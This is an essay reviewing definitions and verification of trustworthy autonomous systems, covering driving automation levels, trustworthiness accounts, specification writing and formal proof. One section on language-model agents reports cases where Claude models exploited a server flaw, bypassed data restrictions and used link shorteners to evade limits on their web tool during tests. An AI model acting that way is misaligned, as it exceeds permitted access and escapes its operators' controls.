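# Trustworthy autonomous systems: how they differ from other AI applications and how they can be verified

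## What an autonomous system is and how it differs from other AI applications

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward goals people have given it, with little or no human supervision, in an environment its designers could not fully predict. Driverless cars, drones, underwater inspection vehicles and care robots are common examples. Many of them use artificial intelligence (AI), usually neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of having a programmer write it line by line. However, many AI applications are not autonomous systems, and the methods for checking one kind only partly apply to the other.

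A program that labels photographs receives an image, returns a word such as "pedestrian", and stops. A wrong label does not change the next photograph. A driverless car may contain the same classifier, but it has to act on the label. Whether it brakes affects what the camera records a moment later, what the driver behind does, and perhaps whether the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The system and its environment affect each other over time, which engineers call a closed loop.

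*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) ranks components by how complex this interaction is. At the simple end are "transformational" components, which can be adequately described by the relation between their input and output values. The photo classifier is one of these. At the complex end are cyber-physical components, which tie computers closely to physical objects, and a car's driving system belongs in this group. A test on a hundred thousand photographs can therefore measure the classifier fairly well but leave most of what matters about the car untested.

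### Where researchers draw the line

Autonomy has no agreed definition. The broadest in common use comes from *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), which calls a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. Under this definition, a robot under full remote control is not autonomous, and one that plans its own path to a point chosen by a remote operator is partly autonomous. The paper accepts that the boundary is blurred. It also separates the level of autonomy (how far the system can do without people) from its scope (how much the system does). A vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture has a narrower scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the owner's day. Widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because the machine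 may be unable to do the added tasks alone.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, gives a stricter definition. An autonomous system must make independent decisions to accomplish goals, work with limited human intervention, and operate in a complex and unpredictable environment. The definition does not require intelligence, and the paper cites Braitenberg's work showing that quite simple machines can behave in ways that look complex once they interact with their surroundings.

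Sifakis and Harel look inside the system instead. They begin with an agent, meaning a system that monitors objects around it and acts on them according to their state. The agent is autonomous if it can achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment, and they trace that ability to five functions:

- perception, which turns sensor data into recognised things;
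- reflection, which builds and updates a model of the surroundings and of the agent itself;
- goal management, which selects the goals to pursue now;
- planning, which works out the commands that will achieve them;
- knowledge management, which maintains and extends what the agent knows.

An earlier version by Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, had self-adaptation in the fifth place.

### One cycle, for a car and a pedestrian

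Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour toward a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. Its cameras, radar and other sensors produce raw signals. The perception function, usually a neural network, matches those signals to concepts in the car's knowledge repository. Here it identifies a pedestrian, two other cars and a traffic light, and gives the position and speed of whatever is moving.

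Reflection puts these findings into a model. The model has variables for the current state, such as the distance to the pedestrian and the car's own speed. It also includes changes that could come next, such as the pedestrian stepping out or the car in the next lane braking. Stored knowledge improves these forecasts, since the repository can hold, for example, the top speed and acceleration of a particular type of car.

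Goal management then picks a set of the designers' predefined goals that the car can pursue together in this situation. Some goals are negative (avoid a collision) and others are positive (reach the destination, save fuel, keep the passengers comfortable). With somebody at the kerb, the car might drop the goal of overtaking the van in front and keep the goal of avoiding a collision. Planning turns the chosen goals into commands for the brakes, accelerator and steering. Knowledge management updates the repository, for instance with a better estimate of how people behave at this type of crossing.

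The cycle then repeats. Sifakis and Harel suggest a cycle of about a tenth of a second for safe driving, during which a car at this speed travels about 1.4 metres. If the pedestrian does step out, the system has to detect this in the next cycle, update its model and brake hard instead of gently. Reaching the destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. Unfinished manoeuvres continue into the next cycle, and any new goal has to be compatible with those still in progress.

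### Why a thermostat and an assembly robot are automated

An automated system follows a fixed control policy in a controlled or predictable environment. Sifakis and Harel give thermostats and lifts as examples and hold that they need none of the five functions. A thermostat receives a number, which needs no interpretation. It switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another, and its goal never changes, so it has nothing to select or plan.

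The supervision test works less well for a thermostat. Fisher and colleagues grant that a thermostat makes decisions and could be said to have the goal of keeping a steady temperature, but they argue that it is too simple for describing it in terms of goals and beliefs to be useful. Their point about useful descriptions is fair, but nobody supervises a thermostat, so it would count as autonomous under their definition as worded.

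An industrial robot on an assembly line is harder to classify. Leahy and colleagues say it may operate independently, "and even intelligently", but they call it automated because the plant strictly controls its surroundings and engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Under the five-function definition, a robot that welds at fixed coordinates is also automated. The classification of a robot that uses a camera to find parts in a bin depends on the version of that definition. In 2018 Sifakis wrote that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the functions, so this robot would be autonomous because it perceives. The 2022 paper derives autonomy from all five functions in combination, so the robot would be automated, or at most somewhere in between.

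The machines that Sifakis compared in 2018 show that there are intermediate cases. An automatic train shuttle gets numerical data on its position and speed, and a controller worked out in advance keeps it safe. A chess robot must read the board from camera images and choose among strategies, but the board stays still while it does so. A football-playing robot must interpret moving images and make decisions in real time, but the rules of the game are fixed and well understood. A driverless car must also deal with other road users who come and go unpredictably, and with traffic rules that are hard to put into formal terms.

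### What the difference does to engineering

The most obvious consequence is that mistakes can injure people. Fisher and colleagues call an action safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant damage to property or damage to the environment, and a moving vehicle performs such actions constantly. Correctness also depends on timing, because events on the road set the deadline, and an otherwise perfect plan is wrong if it arrives half a second late.

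Other agents also create problems that checking each machine separately does not remove. In an example from Sifakis and Harel, four vehicles reach a four-way stop together, and none ever moves because each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule and waits for the others. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) recounts a similar real case in which driverless cars, each following its own programmed logic, blocked an intersection for hours and no single car could clear it.

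The hardest problem is probably specifying the requirements. Conventional safety engineering for cars, as in the ISO 26262 standard, assumes that engineers know the requirements at the start, can divide them among the components, and can then check the product piece by piece from the bottom up. For an autonomous system, nobody can write the full list of requirements. Sifakis and Harel cite a US Department of Transportation typology of 37 cases for light vehicles, many of them hard to analyse because they arise from chance events or from what people and animals do. They also cite an analysis that found 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Longer lists help, but they do not cover what Leahy and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", the features of the environment that designers cannot model because they do not know about them.

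Even for known situations, it is hard to write down what the system should do. People expect a driver to behave reasonably and recognise reasonable behaviour when they see it, but Leahy and colleagues observe that it is very difficult to turn this expectation into a set of requirements. Requiring the system to follow the traffic rules is not enough. Fisher and colleagues mention a driver who moves briefly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash, which may be the right decision.

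Engineers respond partly by narrowing the problem to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. A car's domain might be certain roads in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. This leaves fewer situations to consider, although unexpected ones can still occur, such as a pedestrian on a motorway. The idea comes from the car industry and suits roads because they are fairly orderly. Leahy and colleagues want a more general version for robots in people's homes, where conditions vary in other ways. They also note that engineers lack good methods for telling whether a system has left its domain or its own model of the domain is wrong.

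### The driving levels and the break between 2 and 3

The best-known scale of autonomy applies to road vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human drives with help, for example from adaptive cruise control |
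| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system handles steering and speed in some conditions; the human watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives and watches the road; the human must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives without human help, within limited areas or conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives without human help everywhere |

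SAE uses "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at levels 3 to 5, so it calls a level 4 robotaxi "automated", while the researchers above would call it "autonomous". A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may offer a level 2 feature on one road and a level 3 feature on another. The levels describe intended roles rather than performance, so a high level is not evidence of safety. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

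Sifakis and Harel see a difference in kind between levels 2 and 3 of the six levels of driving automation. Up to level 2, the driver is responsible and can switch the assistance on and off almost at will, while from level 3 the system is responsible for driving. In terms of the five functions, a lane-keeping aid can rely on the human to understand the scene and choose the goals, but a system that drives must do both itself. Refining the aid will therefore not turn it into a system that can drive. They see another large gap between levels 4 and 5, because level 4 systems operate in a restricted area, which removes much of the unpredictability that makes perception hard.

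The objection is good, but it applies more to how people read the scale than to the scale itself. SAE marks a break in the same place by giving levels 3 to 5 their own name, and Heavy Duty Trucking described an SAE chart that uses two colours to separate technologies that need human supervision from those that do not. Sifakis and Harel are also slightly wrong to describe level 3 as requiring human supervision, since a level 3 driver may look away and only has to respond to the system's prompts. SAE has also found this part of the scale hard to define. Its 2021 revision added language to clarify the distinction between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Sifakis and Harel's practical worry still holds, because a driver who has to take back control needs enough information and time to understand the situation, and conditions on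 the road may not allow that.

### Agents built on language models

Until recently, autonomous systems were easy to distinguish from chatbots and similar software. In 2022, Sifakis and Harel could call autonomous systems "very different" from intelligent personal assistants without further explanation. Software agents have since made the distinction much harder to draw.

Such an agent puts a large language model, a neural network trained on text, inside a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing commands or using software tools, updates its memory and starts over. Unlike traditional automation, which follows predefined sequences, these agents compose new sequences and change tactics as they go, often for hours with no person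 checking the steps. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and some actions are irreversible. These agents meet Fisher and colleagues' definition of autonomy, with little room for argument.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions its Claude models had taken on real websites and servers during tests and in-house work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-access tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which the model Claude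 Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, with the words "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Sifakis, writing in September 2026, maintains that such agents are still a long way from autonomy in the physical world. He writes that agents can reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document, but safety-critical systems must keep failures to around one in a hundred million hours of operation, which AI components alone cannot guarantee. Finding a hole in a server and running commands through it takes much more skill than booking a table, so his examples understate what agents can do. Anthropic's account does support his point about reliability,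 because the models did difficult things that the people running them had not intended. He also cites an assessment by the research firm Forrester that roughly three-quarters of enterprises were adopting agents in 2026 but only a small minority were running them in production.

The supervision test no longer separates the two classes, and neither do the three conditions of Leahy and colleagues. The live web is complex and unpredictable, and Leahy and colleagues include high-frequency trading programs, which have no body, among the systems they have in mind. The five functions seemed more likely to separate the classes, because the 2022 paper required autonomous systems to be built from cyber-physical components. But Sifakis has now regrouped the functions into three modules around a knowledge base, and he applies the scheme to both a driving agent and a "Communicator" that only handles messages.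 The Communicator works out what a sender wants, predicts how the sender may react to different replies, and clears old messages when its storage runs low.

One could still object that a language model does not really have the functions, because it has no separate world model or list of goals that an engineer could inspect. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) note that such agents lack the explicit models on which some forms of mathematical proof depend. The group, which includes Sifakis, also holds that functionality defines autonomy, whatever the technique, and describes AI agents as evolving into autonomous systems. On that view, the lack of an explicit model makes an agent harder to check but does not make it less autonomous.

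Only a definition that includes the physical world separates autonomous systems from other AI applications. That choice is defensible because physical systems face hard deadlines and can cause irreversible injuries, but it reflects stakes and engineering more than autonomy. The boundary may not last long in practice either. Al-Refai and colleagues survey proposals to use language-model agents in power systems, vehicles and drones.

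### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers have separate terms for the different questions people ask before relying on an autonomous system. One of these terms is verification, the process of determining whether a system meets its stated requirements. Leahy and colleagues give an example of a requirement: "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify that a system meets it, engineers have to check the whole loop, from the sensor signals that count as seeing a pedestrian, through the decision to stop, to the brakes that carry it out. Each stage has its own terms and methods, and a result about one stage does not automatically apply to the next.

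Validation means checking whether the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real need. Ten feet may be too little on an icy street. A car that stops for everyone within reach of the kerb may satisfy the rule but never get through a city centre. A lift that meets its requirements usually serves the need too, because people have long known what a lift must do. The requirements for an autonomous system are incomplete, so a car can pass every check on its list and then meet a situation that the list left out. Sifakis and Harel often use "validation" for testing a whole system against its specifications, which is verification under the definitions here.

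Certification is a decision by a regulator or another recognised body that a system meets the rules for its use. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. The rules are regulations, which an acknowledged authority issues to ensure safe design and operation. Standards, usually written by panels of experts, give guidance on how to prove compliance. A certificate can therefore be no better than the rules behind it, and when Fisher and colleagues reviewed the existing standards in 2020, they found that most had little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty.

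## What "trustworthy" means and how it becomes a requirement that can be checked

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as the belief or attitude that a system is helpful and beneficial in achieving the user's goal, particularly in uncertain situations. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, or of the people who make and run it, and does not depend on anyone's opinion. Passengers may doze in a car that cannot handle the next junction, and patients may refuse a care robot that would have helped them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill calls these misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. A survey of passengers therefore measures their trust in a car but is poor evidence of whether the car is trustworthy.

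Engineers still cannot ignore people's attitude to a system, because people will not use one they believe is dangerous. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) calls for systems to be safe and also to look safe to the people around them. A car that always stops in time, but only just, would be safe without looking safe.

### Four accounts of a trustworthy system

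Abeywickrama and colleagues call a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation generate positive outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. They say this can depend on many factors, including explainability, robustness, security, verification, regulation and ethics. Their paper came out of a September 2021 workshop, and they wrote it for the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a £33 million set of linked research projects. A Hub coordinated six of the projects, called Nodes, which each covered one topic (resilience, trust, functionality, verifiability, security, or governance and regulation).

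The definition covers the makers and operators as well as the machine, which is sensible for systems such as robotaxis that need maintenance and remote staff. But it does not specify whose outcomes count. A car that gets its passenger to work early by forcing its way through junctions produces a positive outcome for only one person. The factors also mix qualities of the system, such as robustness, with ways of checking them, such as verification. A system can be robust before anyone has verified it, but until then nobody has good grounds for relying on it.

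Mousavi and colleagues, who worked in the Verifiability Node, reduce trustworthiness to reliability and "beneficiality". Beneficiality concerns why a system acts and whether its decisions are for the user's benefit. They give the example of the killer robot in the film *The Terminator*, which greater reliability would make worse. They also mention real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows.

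Sifakis and Harel's 2022 definition is closer to ordinary engineering. They define a trustworthy system as one that behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, and harmful interactions with people and surroundings, including misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Testers can cover a camera, jam a signal or have a passenger grab the wheel, and see how the system responds. The definition also allows for degrees of trustworthiness, because engineers can estimate how often a system fails and how long it stays available. However, it doesn't limit what can be expected of a system, so a robot that kills people would meet the definition if its owners expect it to kill them.

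By 2026, Sifakis had concluded that an agent's behaviour was not enough to show that it is trustworthy. He now divides an agent's properties into behavioural and cognitive ones. Behavioural properties, which an observer can define from inputs and outputs alone, are safety, security and progress toward the agent's goals. Cognitive properties concern what the agent knows and how it uses that knowledge. Some of these are normative (whether its decisions respect legal, institutional and moral rules), and others concern how it chooses and plans its goals. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, an observer cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is lying or ignorant.

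General guidelines for AI take another approach and list principles. The best-known European list is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group presented after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and the guidelines turn this into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
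- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Sifakis considers much of this kind of work wishful thinking, because it lacks precise definitions and methods for checking them. Fairness has a clear meaning in operating system scheduling, where it can mean that no program waits forever for processor time. For a robotaxi service, it might mean equal waiting times across neighbourhoods, equal accuracy in detecting pedestrians of every skin colour, or taking turns at junctions. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that some definitions of fairness conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them. "Wishful thinking" is a little harsh, since a list can at least remind developers to consider privacy, but they can't test a car for fairness until they define the term precisely.

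The accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light on an empty street. Nobody is hurt, so under the UK definition the outcome was harmless, and an investigator would look at the design and operation that allowed it. Under the 2022 definition the car failed, assuming people expect it to stop at red lights. Sifakis would now also ask whether the car knew the light was red and knew the rule. The European list raises the questions of who is accountable and whether anyone can explain the decision.

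### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers reject all four accounts because they think only people and institutions can be trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to the European expert group's position that the technology itself, not just its makers, can be worthy of trust. He grants that a passenger can have confidence in a driverless car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. In his view this is only reliance, because trust also requires that the other party could betray it, and that the trusting person expects them to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment they ought to honour.

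When a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the couch, the owner may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. Ryan also borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy, because his motive is wrong. A car has no motives of the kind trustworthiness requires, and nobody can sensibly blame it.

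Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a machine trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to avoid responsibility. When a fault in a car's decision-making causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to use the car's independence as an excuse.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer an account of trustworthiness that machines can satisfy. On their view, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and a machine has obligations because it has a function. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, compare this to a heart, which ought to pump blood because that is its function. The obligation applies only in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation unit that is never installed does not violate its obligation.

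Kelp and Simion answer the point about betrayal by distinguishing two senses of "expect". If a colleague brings extra sandwiches every day, the others may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they have no right to complain if he doesn't. A right to complain requires a norm, and Kelp and Simion argue that a machine's function provides one. They also point out that people say they trust their new, well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, and that Ryan's side has to treat all such talk as a mistake.

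YouTube's recommendation system poses a serious difficulty for this account. If its function is to keep people watching, it could do so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching, but not for preventing conspiracy theories or doing the morally right thing. This reply is consistent, but it means that calling a system trustworthy conveys little unless its function is specified. Engineers can accept this because they already limit their claims about a car to its operational design domain.

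Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, takes the middle position that the technology has to be reliable and the people and institutions around it trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network of well-meaning people and reliable parts can still treat some group unjustly. Song's division is still probably the most useful for autonomous systems, because it lets engineers test the machine and keeps people accountable. Ryan accepts trust in the people and organisations behind AI, and Sifakis also holds that responsibility must stay with developers and operators. The dispute affects who should be held responsible for a crash much more than what engineers should check beforehand.

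### What a survey of the literature can settle

Once a system's function has been named, someone still has to decide which qualities matter for it. To identify such qualities, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed more than 60 papers and standards on autonomous systems, human-robot interaction and computer-controlled physical systems. They collected the words each source used to describe a trustworthy system and grouped those with related meanings, so that "stable", "predictable" and "reputable" all went under reliability. They then counted the words and sorted them into eight categories, ordered from most objective to most subjective.

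| Category | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does its tasks without entering a failure mode |
| Reliability | Performs consistently under stated conditions |
| Robustness | Copes with adverse conditions and can adapt to new ones |
| Security | Resists malicious access and interference |
| Compatibility | Works alongside other systems and users |
| Usability | Lets people achieve their goals with it |
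| Regulatability | Is open enough for others to verify and explain |
| Ethical | Does good, avoids harm, acts fairly and preserves human decisions |

The survey is a good guide to what researchers write about, but it cannot show which qualities matter most. A word may be common simply because the quality is easy to measure or an influential standard used it. Counting words therefore cannot test the claim by Devitt, a researcher cited by Chance and colleagues, that reliability and accuracy are the two central pillars and that everything else stems from them. Sorting the words into categories also took judgement, and another team could reasonably have ended up with six categories or ten. For example, safety has no category of its own, and parts of it fall under functionality and ethics, while reliability is both a category and an item in the full definition of security.

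It also cannot resolve conflicts between qualities. Chance and colleagues describe a driverless car trying to cross a market square full of people. If the car stays still, it does no harm but makes no progress. Human drivers in the UK usually creep forward to signal that they want to cross, and the crowd lets them through. Chance and colleagues draw no general rule from this, since the right trade-off may depend on the application and the local culture.

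The paper proposes that regulators, developers, users and bystanders choose the qualities that matter for each application and rate the risk attached to each quality. High-risk qualities would then need consistent evidence from several independent methods. This procedure is reasonable, but the groups would still have to settle their disagreements. For example, a car's passenger and the people around the car may want different things from it. The paper also suggests a public star rating based on how much independent evidence supports the system, but buyers could not learn from the rating how those disagreements were settled.

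### Turning "drive considerately near pedestrians" into a rule

Once people agree on a quality, someone has to turn it into a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024) describes the requirements for safety-critical autonomous systems as often vague and flexible. Road rules are an example, because they were written for people. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible but "do not cut in". Learners pick up the usual interpretation from an instructor and many hours on the road, and the driving test checks that they have, but software needs the rule stated more explicitly.

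A team that has to make a car "drive considerately near pedestrians" must first choose a behaviour it can observe. Considerate driving includes giving way, not startling people, not following a slow walker too closely and not splashing the queue at a bus stop. If the team only requires that the car not pass people closely at speed, it could meet that requirement and still splash the queue.

Next, the team decides to measure the car's speed and its distance from each person. These measurements leave out the pedestrian's point of view. Two metres may be plenty for a builder directing traffic but alarming for someone with a white cane.

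A requirement that can be checked needs numbers. Suppose a rule limits cars within 2 metres of a pedestrian to 15 kilometres an hour. A car that passes at 1.9 metres and 16 kilometres an hour breaks the rule, while one that passes at 2.1 metres and 50 kilometres an hour obeys it, although almost everyone would consider the second car's behaviour worse. A limit that rises gradually with distance would help, but somebody would still have to choose how fast it rises.

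The team can now write the rule in a formal language. Sifakis and Harel recommend a temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", combined with phrases such as "for every vehicle" and basic facts such as the distance between two objects. The rule becomes:

*Always, for every pedestrian p: if distance(car, p) < 2 m, then speed(car) ≤ 15 km/h.*

To check a simulated drive, software replaces "every pedestrian" with the particular people in the scene. It then turns the formula into a simple state machine that follows the drive moment by moment and flags any violation. Two engineers who run this check on the same data will get the same answer, whereas they could disagree about whether the car drove "considerately".

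But "always" allows no exceptions. If a person steps out from behind a parked van, 1.5 metres from a car doing 40 kilometres an hour, the car breaks the rule at once. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it would still need about 1.2 seconds to slow to 15 kilometres an hour. The team adds an exception for a car that is already braking as hard as it can. But this exception lets a car drive fast past every parked van and brake hard whenever someone appears, which no considerate driver would do.

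A parked car also obeys the rule, so the team adds a second rule that the car must move off within ten seconds of stopping for pedestrians. No car can guarantee this, because people may stay in front of it. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar problem with a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that generates controllers from specifications would allow for the possibility that the walls might move and hit the robot, and would report that no controller could comply. Adding the assumption that walls stay still changes the result. The team can likewise assume that pedestrians will leave a gap of a certain width. In the market square this assumption may be false, and the second rule then doesn't require the car to move, even though the conflict was hardest there.

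The last loss comes from measurement. A simulator can supply the true distance to every person, but a car on the road can only estimate it. If the team checks the rule against the car's records, "every pedestrian" becomes "every object that the car has recognised as a pedestrian". The car could pass too close to someone its cameras missed, and the records would show no violation.

Verification checks whether the car meets the finished rule, but checking whether the car is considerate is validation, and for that the team would have to ask pedestrians. Chance and colleagues suggest questionnaires, polls and user feedback for such qualities, and the answers might lead the team to change the 2-metre figure. Instead of writing a rule, the team could train the car on examples of considerate human driving. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that some developers now state requirements only through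 such examples. Examples may preserve more of what "considerate" means, but the team would then have no explicit rule to check the car against.

### Whether tests of behaviour are enough

Sifakis would say that even a perfect rule of this kind is not enough, because he concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot establish cognitive properties. His example is an AI system that passes the ordinary driving test. The system has shown only that its outputs match those of a competent driver under test conditions. When a person passes, the examiner also assumes that the candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend and can make moral judgements in unforeseen situations. Sifakis cites John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives convincing answers in Chinese by following a rulebook.

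He also sketches how engineers might specify such properties. Suppose agent *x* performs a prohibited action *a*, such as speeding past a pedestrian. There are two cases:

*does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))*: the agent acts while knowing that the action is not permitted.

*does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a))*: the agent acts without knowing this.

Here, an agent "knows" a statement if its knowledge base contains it, even if the statement is false. Both cases look the same to someone watching from the pavement, but in the first, engineers have to change the agent's priorities, and in the second, they have to supply the missing knowledge. To tell the cases apart, they need to inspect the knowledge base, but Sifakis accepts that current AI systems generally do not have one that people can inspect.

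One counter-argument is that safety depends on what the car does, because its speed and position determine whether it injures a pedestrian, regardless of what information it has. Sifakis's own classification supports this, since he counts safety as a behavioural property. He treats a fatal crash, in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck, as a safety failure rather than an ethical decision by the system. In 2022, he and Harel also held that simulation and testing were the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system.

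His better reply is that nobody can observe all of a car's behaviour. A finite number of tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. If engineers knew that the car understood the situation and reasoned consistently, they would have reason to expect it to behave well in situations they had not tested. Testers often assume this consistency already, for example when they infer that a car that can cross a crowded junction can cross a quieter one. Sifakis reports that driving software does not always meet this expectation in simulation.

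However, those simulations were themselves tests of behaviour, and they exposed a lack of consistency without anyone inspecting a knowledge base. Behavioural tests can therefore refute at least some cognitive properties, even if they cannot establish them. They cannot establish safety either, so the line between the two groups is less sharp than Sifakis makes it.

If knowledge matters mainly as a reason to expect good behaviour in new situations, other evidence may also provide that reason. For instance, engineers could add a mechanism that blocks the car from entering a junction on red. Sifakis points out that this would not show that the car recognises the prohibition, but people on the crossing would be just as safe as long as the mechanism worked. His distinction matters more for honesty, because telling a lie from a mistake requires some idea of what the speaker believed.

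Sifakis nevertheless wants people to establish both kinds of property before they use a system where trust is essential. He calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for some applications "a dangerous lure". Current systems rarely let anyone inspect their knowledge, so this standard would probably take existing robotaxis off the road whatever their safety record. Removing them would be hard to justify if that record were long and clearly better than human drivers', but much easier if it were too short to show whether robotaxis are safer.

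## Mathematical proof about decisions and control

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification. Unlike a finite set of tests, a proof can cover every speed and distance within a range, including combinations that nobody would think to try.

Besides the specification, a proof needs a model of the system and assumptions about the environment. As Leahy and colleagues point out, many systems are too complex to verify directly, so engineers verify a model that keeps the features relevant to the requirement. The model might reduce a car to a position, a speed and a braking rate, and leave out the temperature of its tyres. An assumption might be that no pedestrian moves faster than 10 metres per second. The proof shows only that the system meets the specification if the model is accurate and the assumptions hold. If either condition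 fails, the proof gives no information about what happens.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking searches every state that a model can reach. Suppose a care robot must never be in a doorway while the door is closed. The robot can be before, in or past the doorway, and the door can be open or closed, so the model has six possible states. The robot enters only when the door is open, but the door may open or close at any time. Starting with the robot before the doorway and the door closed, a model checker finds a violation: the door opens, the robot enters, and the door closes. It reports this sequence as a counterexample.

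The engineers could then fit a sensor that stops the door from closing on anything, and add it to the model. The checker now finds five reachable combinations, none of which breaks the rule, so the proof is complete. The proof depends on the sensor working. The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of variables, because 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations.

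Distances and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list all their values. Theorem proving handles them by deriving the result from logical rules, with a computer checking each step. Suppose a robot is a distance *d* from a wall, moving toward it at speed *v*, and can brake at rate *b*. The claim to prove is that the robot will not hit the wall if *v*² ≤ 2*bd* when it starts braking.

The proof uses the quantity *v*² − 2*bd*. During braking, *v* falls at rate *b*, so *v*² changes at rate −2*bv*. The distance falls at rate *v*, so −2*bd* changes at rate +2*bv*. The two changes cancel, so the quantity stays constant, and if it starts at or below zero, it remains there. If the robot reaches the wall, *d* is zero, so *v*² can't be more than zero and the robot has already stopped. This short proof covers every speed, distance and braking rate, but someone had to find a quantity that stays constant.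 For realistic systems, finding such a quantity is slow work for specialists.

### Proving what an agent decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply model checking to the part of a system that makes high-level choices. They write this part as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and separate it from the control system that handles steering or thrust. A plan has a trigger, a condition on what the agent believes, and a list of actions. For example, when a car has the goal of reaching the speed limit and believes it can accelerate, it accelerates.

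Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's program on a virtual machine that can go back to each choice and try the alternatives. It therefore checks the code that will control the vehicle rather than a separate model that might differ from it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same tool partly for this reason, and notes that checking before the system operates does not slow the agent down.

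One of their examples is a cruise-control agent, which can receive four pieces of information: that the distance to the car in front is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. The checker tries all combinations, even one in which the driver brakes and accelerates together. Dennis and colleagues proved the following property:

*Always: if the agent accelerates, then it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.*

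This is weaker than a proof that the car will not hit anything. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the agent believes the road is clear, accelerates and hits the motorcycle, but the theorem remains true. Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety property, "always not bad", with "always, the agent believes not bad", and state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its effects on the world.

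Their explanation of the formula is also weaker than the formula itself. They say it means that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but an agent with no information at all would meet that condition. The formula requires the agent to believe that things are fine. The cruise-control property is of this stronger kind, since the agent may not accelerate merely because it has heard nothing.

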